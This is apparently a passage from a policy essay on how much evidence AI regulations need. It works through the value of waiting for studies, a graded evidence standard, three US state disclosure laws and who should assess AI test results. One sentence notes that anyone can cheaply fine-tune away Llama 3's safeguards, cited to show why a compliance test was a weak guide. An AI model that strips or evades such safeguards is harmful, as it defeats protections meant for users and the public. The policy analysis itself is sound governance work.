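Waiting can be worthwhile when more evidence is coming. Suppose officials think p is either 8% or 0.5%, with equal probability, and could find out which through a six-month study costing $2 million. The risk is spread evenly over five years, so waiting six months would give up a tenth of the testing rule's benefit. Over the full five years, the rule would prevent an expected loss of $160 million if p is 8%, but only $10 million if p is 0.5%.

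| Option | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and keep it | $35 million |
| Wait for the study and adopt the rule only if p is 8% | $45 million |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it if p is 0.5%, after spending $10 million | $48.5 million |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it if p is 0.5%, after spending $25 million | $41 million |

In this example, waiting is better than a permanent rule, but a rule that officials can repeal cheaply is better than either. If half of the danger fell within the first six months, waiting would be worth only $13 million. The figures also depend on the study giving a clear and correct answer. Officials who wait for a trial as small as RAND's planning exercise may learn little from it.

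OMB suggests asking peer reviewers to consider this kind of analysis, which estimates whether more research would reduce the uncertainties that matter. If nobody is collecting the evidence, as Casper and colleagues fear, waiting for it has no value.

### A graded standard

Officials should require stronger evidence for measures that cost more or are harder to undo. The standard below applies this principle to five common decisions.

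| Decision | Evidence that suffices | What officials should also do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing or question a company | One public paper that gives the model, the test date and the tasks | Invite a critic and put the paper's main limits in the record |
| Fund a replication | A plausible result that would affect a decision if it held up | State in advance which result would change the decision |
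| Require disclosure | A credible account of how harm could happen, and signs that developers have relevant information that outsiders lack | Decide who will read the reports and what they can do about them |
| Restrict a product | Two independent tests of the current version against a suitable baseline, at least one of them outside the developer's control, and an estimate of how much harm the restriction would prevent | Commission an outside review, allow appeals and set an expiry date |
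| Impose a lasting ban | Several kinds of evidence that agree after critics have examined the data, and good reason to think that narrower measures would fail | Leave the decision to the legislature and schedule reviews |

A hearing takes few resources, but it gives a paper authority that is hard to take back. Senator Manchin would have come closer to this standard in 2023 if he had read out the MIT preprint's limitations as well as its abstract.

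Replications often cost much less than the decisions that depend on them. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, less than 4% of the cost of the hypothetical testing rule.

Restrictions need a bigger step up in evidence, because a mistake can take a useful product away from people who rely on it. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) write that test results could plausibly lead the European Commission's AI Office to demand safety measures, order a model off the market or impose fines under the EU's AI Act. They want tests used for such decisions to be valid, reproducible and portable (easy for another institution to run on its own equipment). In their example, Meta's test of how often its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests would have been a poor guide, because anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply remove its safeguards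 by training it a little further.

In an emergency, officials may have only one credible test. If the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, that test can justify a restriction that lapses after perhaps 60 days unless a second test confirms the first. Without such a limit, officials could call anything an emergency and never look for better evidence.

The standard doesn't require journal review for any of the five decisions. For restrictions and bans, a review that the agency commissions is more useful because the reviewers can see the data and consider the exact claim at issue. A good journal article still helps, especially when its referees asked for the analysis the agency needs.

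The standard also applies to claims that AI is safe or that it can't do something. If a mistake would do equal harm either way, lifting a restriction requires evidence as strong as imposing one. An agency that replaces its benefits staff with an AI system will struggle to reverse the decision after the staff have left, so the agency needs to test the system on its own cases first rather than rely on a benchmark score.

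### Three state disclosure laws

Recent laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, reports that it covers large AI developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

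The case for requiring disclosure is strong. For instance, outsiders learned how close Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up was to a factor of two only because METR had seen the private version of the company's risk report. Whether a state law would reveal such details depends on how much companies may redact.

New York's revenue threshold doesn't depend on a benchmark that may soon be obsolete, but it misses small companies with dangerous models. Casper and colleagues defend similarly crude thresholds, based on computing power or cost, for process rules. A company covered by mistake has to do extra paperwork but doesn't lose a product.

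The amount of harm these laws would prevent directly is much less certain. Suppose that compliance costs ten developers $2 million each a year and that the harm would cost $10 billion. If disclosure prevented 10% of that loss, the laws would break even if the harm had a 2% chance of happening each year. If disclosure prevented only 1%, that chance would have to be 20%. No good evidence shows whether 10% or 1% is closer to the truth. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is also at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so some companies might rather pay it than publish something embarrassing.

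The laws are easier to defend as a source of evidence for later decisions, if someone studies the reports. Reports filed within 72 hours will often contain early guesses, so officials should not treat them as settled findings. California's 15-day deadline allows time for a fuller account but leaves other developers exposed to the same problem for longer.

Audits cost more than publishing a document, so Illinois should have better evidence that they work. Auditors also need agreed standards, and Paskov and colleagues found none for evaluations of general-purpose AI in 2024. The delay until 2028 gives Illinois time to help develop these standards. If auditors check only that a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass.

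Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. Those decisions fit a standard that requires stronger evidence for more restrictive laws, because SB 1047 would have barred some releases, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information. But Newsom had also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, so the strength of the evidence may not have been the deciding factor.

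### Review dates and reversibility

A rule that depends on what AI can do needs a date for checking whether its assumptions still hold. For instance, a threshold based on METR's time horizon would be off by a factor of about 100 after two years at the recent rate of growth. Officials should review such thresholds at least once a year. Whistleblower protections don't depend on a particular model's abilities, so they need less frequent review.

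If nobody completes the review, a restriction should expire, because its supporters ought to show that it is still necessary. A disclosure rule, however, should continue, because ending it would cut off the evidence the next review needs.

Officials can also decide in advance which test results would lead them to tighten or loosen a rule. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if a specified test detects it. Officials would have to keep some of the test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

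Failing to act can also have irreversible consequences. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, whereas if the release is delayed by a month, users lose only a month of use. If two competently run tests give conflicting results shortly before such a release, the evidence may be too weak to justify a ban but strong enough to justify one short delay. A series of delays would amount to a ban and should require evidence as strong as a ban does.

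### Who could assess the evidence

The people who assess the science should not also decide how much risk the public must accept. OMB tells peer reviewers to leave that choice to the government, and the *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations for a similar reason. Reviewers can still say which decisions the evidence would support if officials accepted a given level of risk.

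For technical tests, the US government already has NIST's AI centre, which can run models itself. But the centre makes mistakes, so outside reviewers should check its most influential findings before publication. In 2025, for example, it made an overly broad claim about the cost of DeepSeek's models. For slower and more contested questions, agencies can ask the National Academy of Sciences. OMB generally presumes that the Academy's official reports need no further review.

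Congress is less well equipped. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give members independent advice on new technologies, but closed it in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for bringing it back, and notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ about two lobbyists for every three members of Congress. Moran writes for a group that campaigns against corporate influence, but Congress needs independent advice whether or not it distrusts lobbyists. The Congressional Research Service can summarize studies and correct its own reports quickly, but it doesn't test AI models. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has a technology assessment team that could take on some of this work without a new law.

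Paskov and colleagues propose a standing task force of independent researchers within the bodies that the EU AI Act created. They want it to update testing standards as models and methods change, because they think a rigid standard could do more harm than having none.

State governments could share a small technical office instead of each hiring its own specialists. Twenty specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost $5 million a year, a tenth of the cost of the hypothetical testing rule. When a legislator wants to cite a new preprint, the office could write a two-page memo within two weeks explaining what the researchers tested, which claims go beyond that, and whether the evidence is strong enough for a hearing, a disclosure rule or a restriction.
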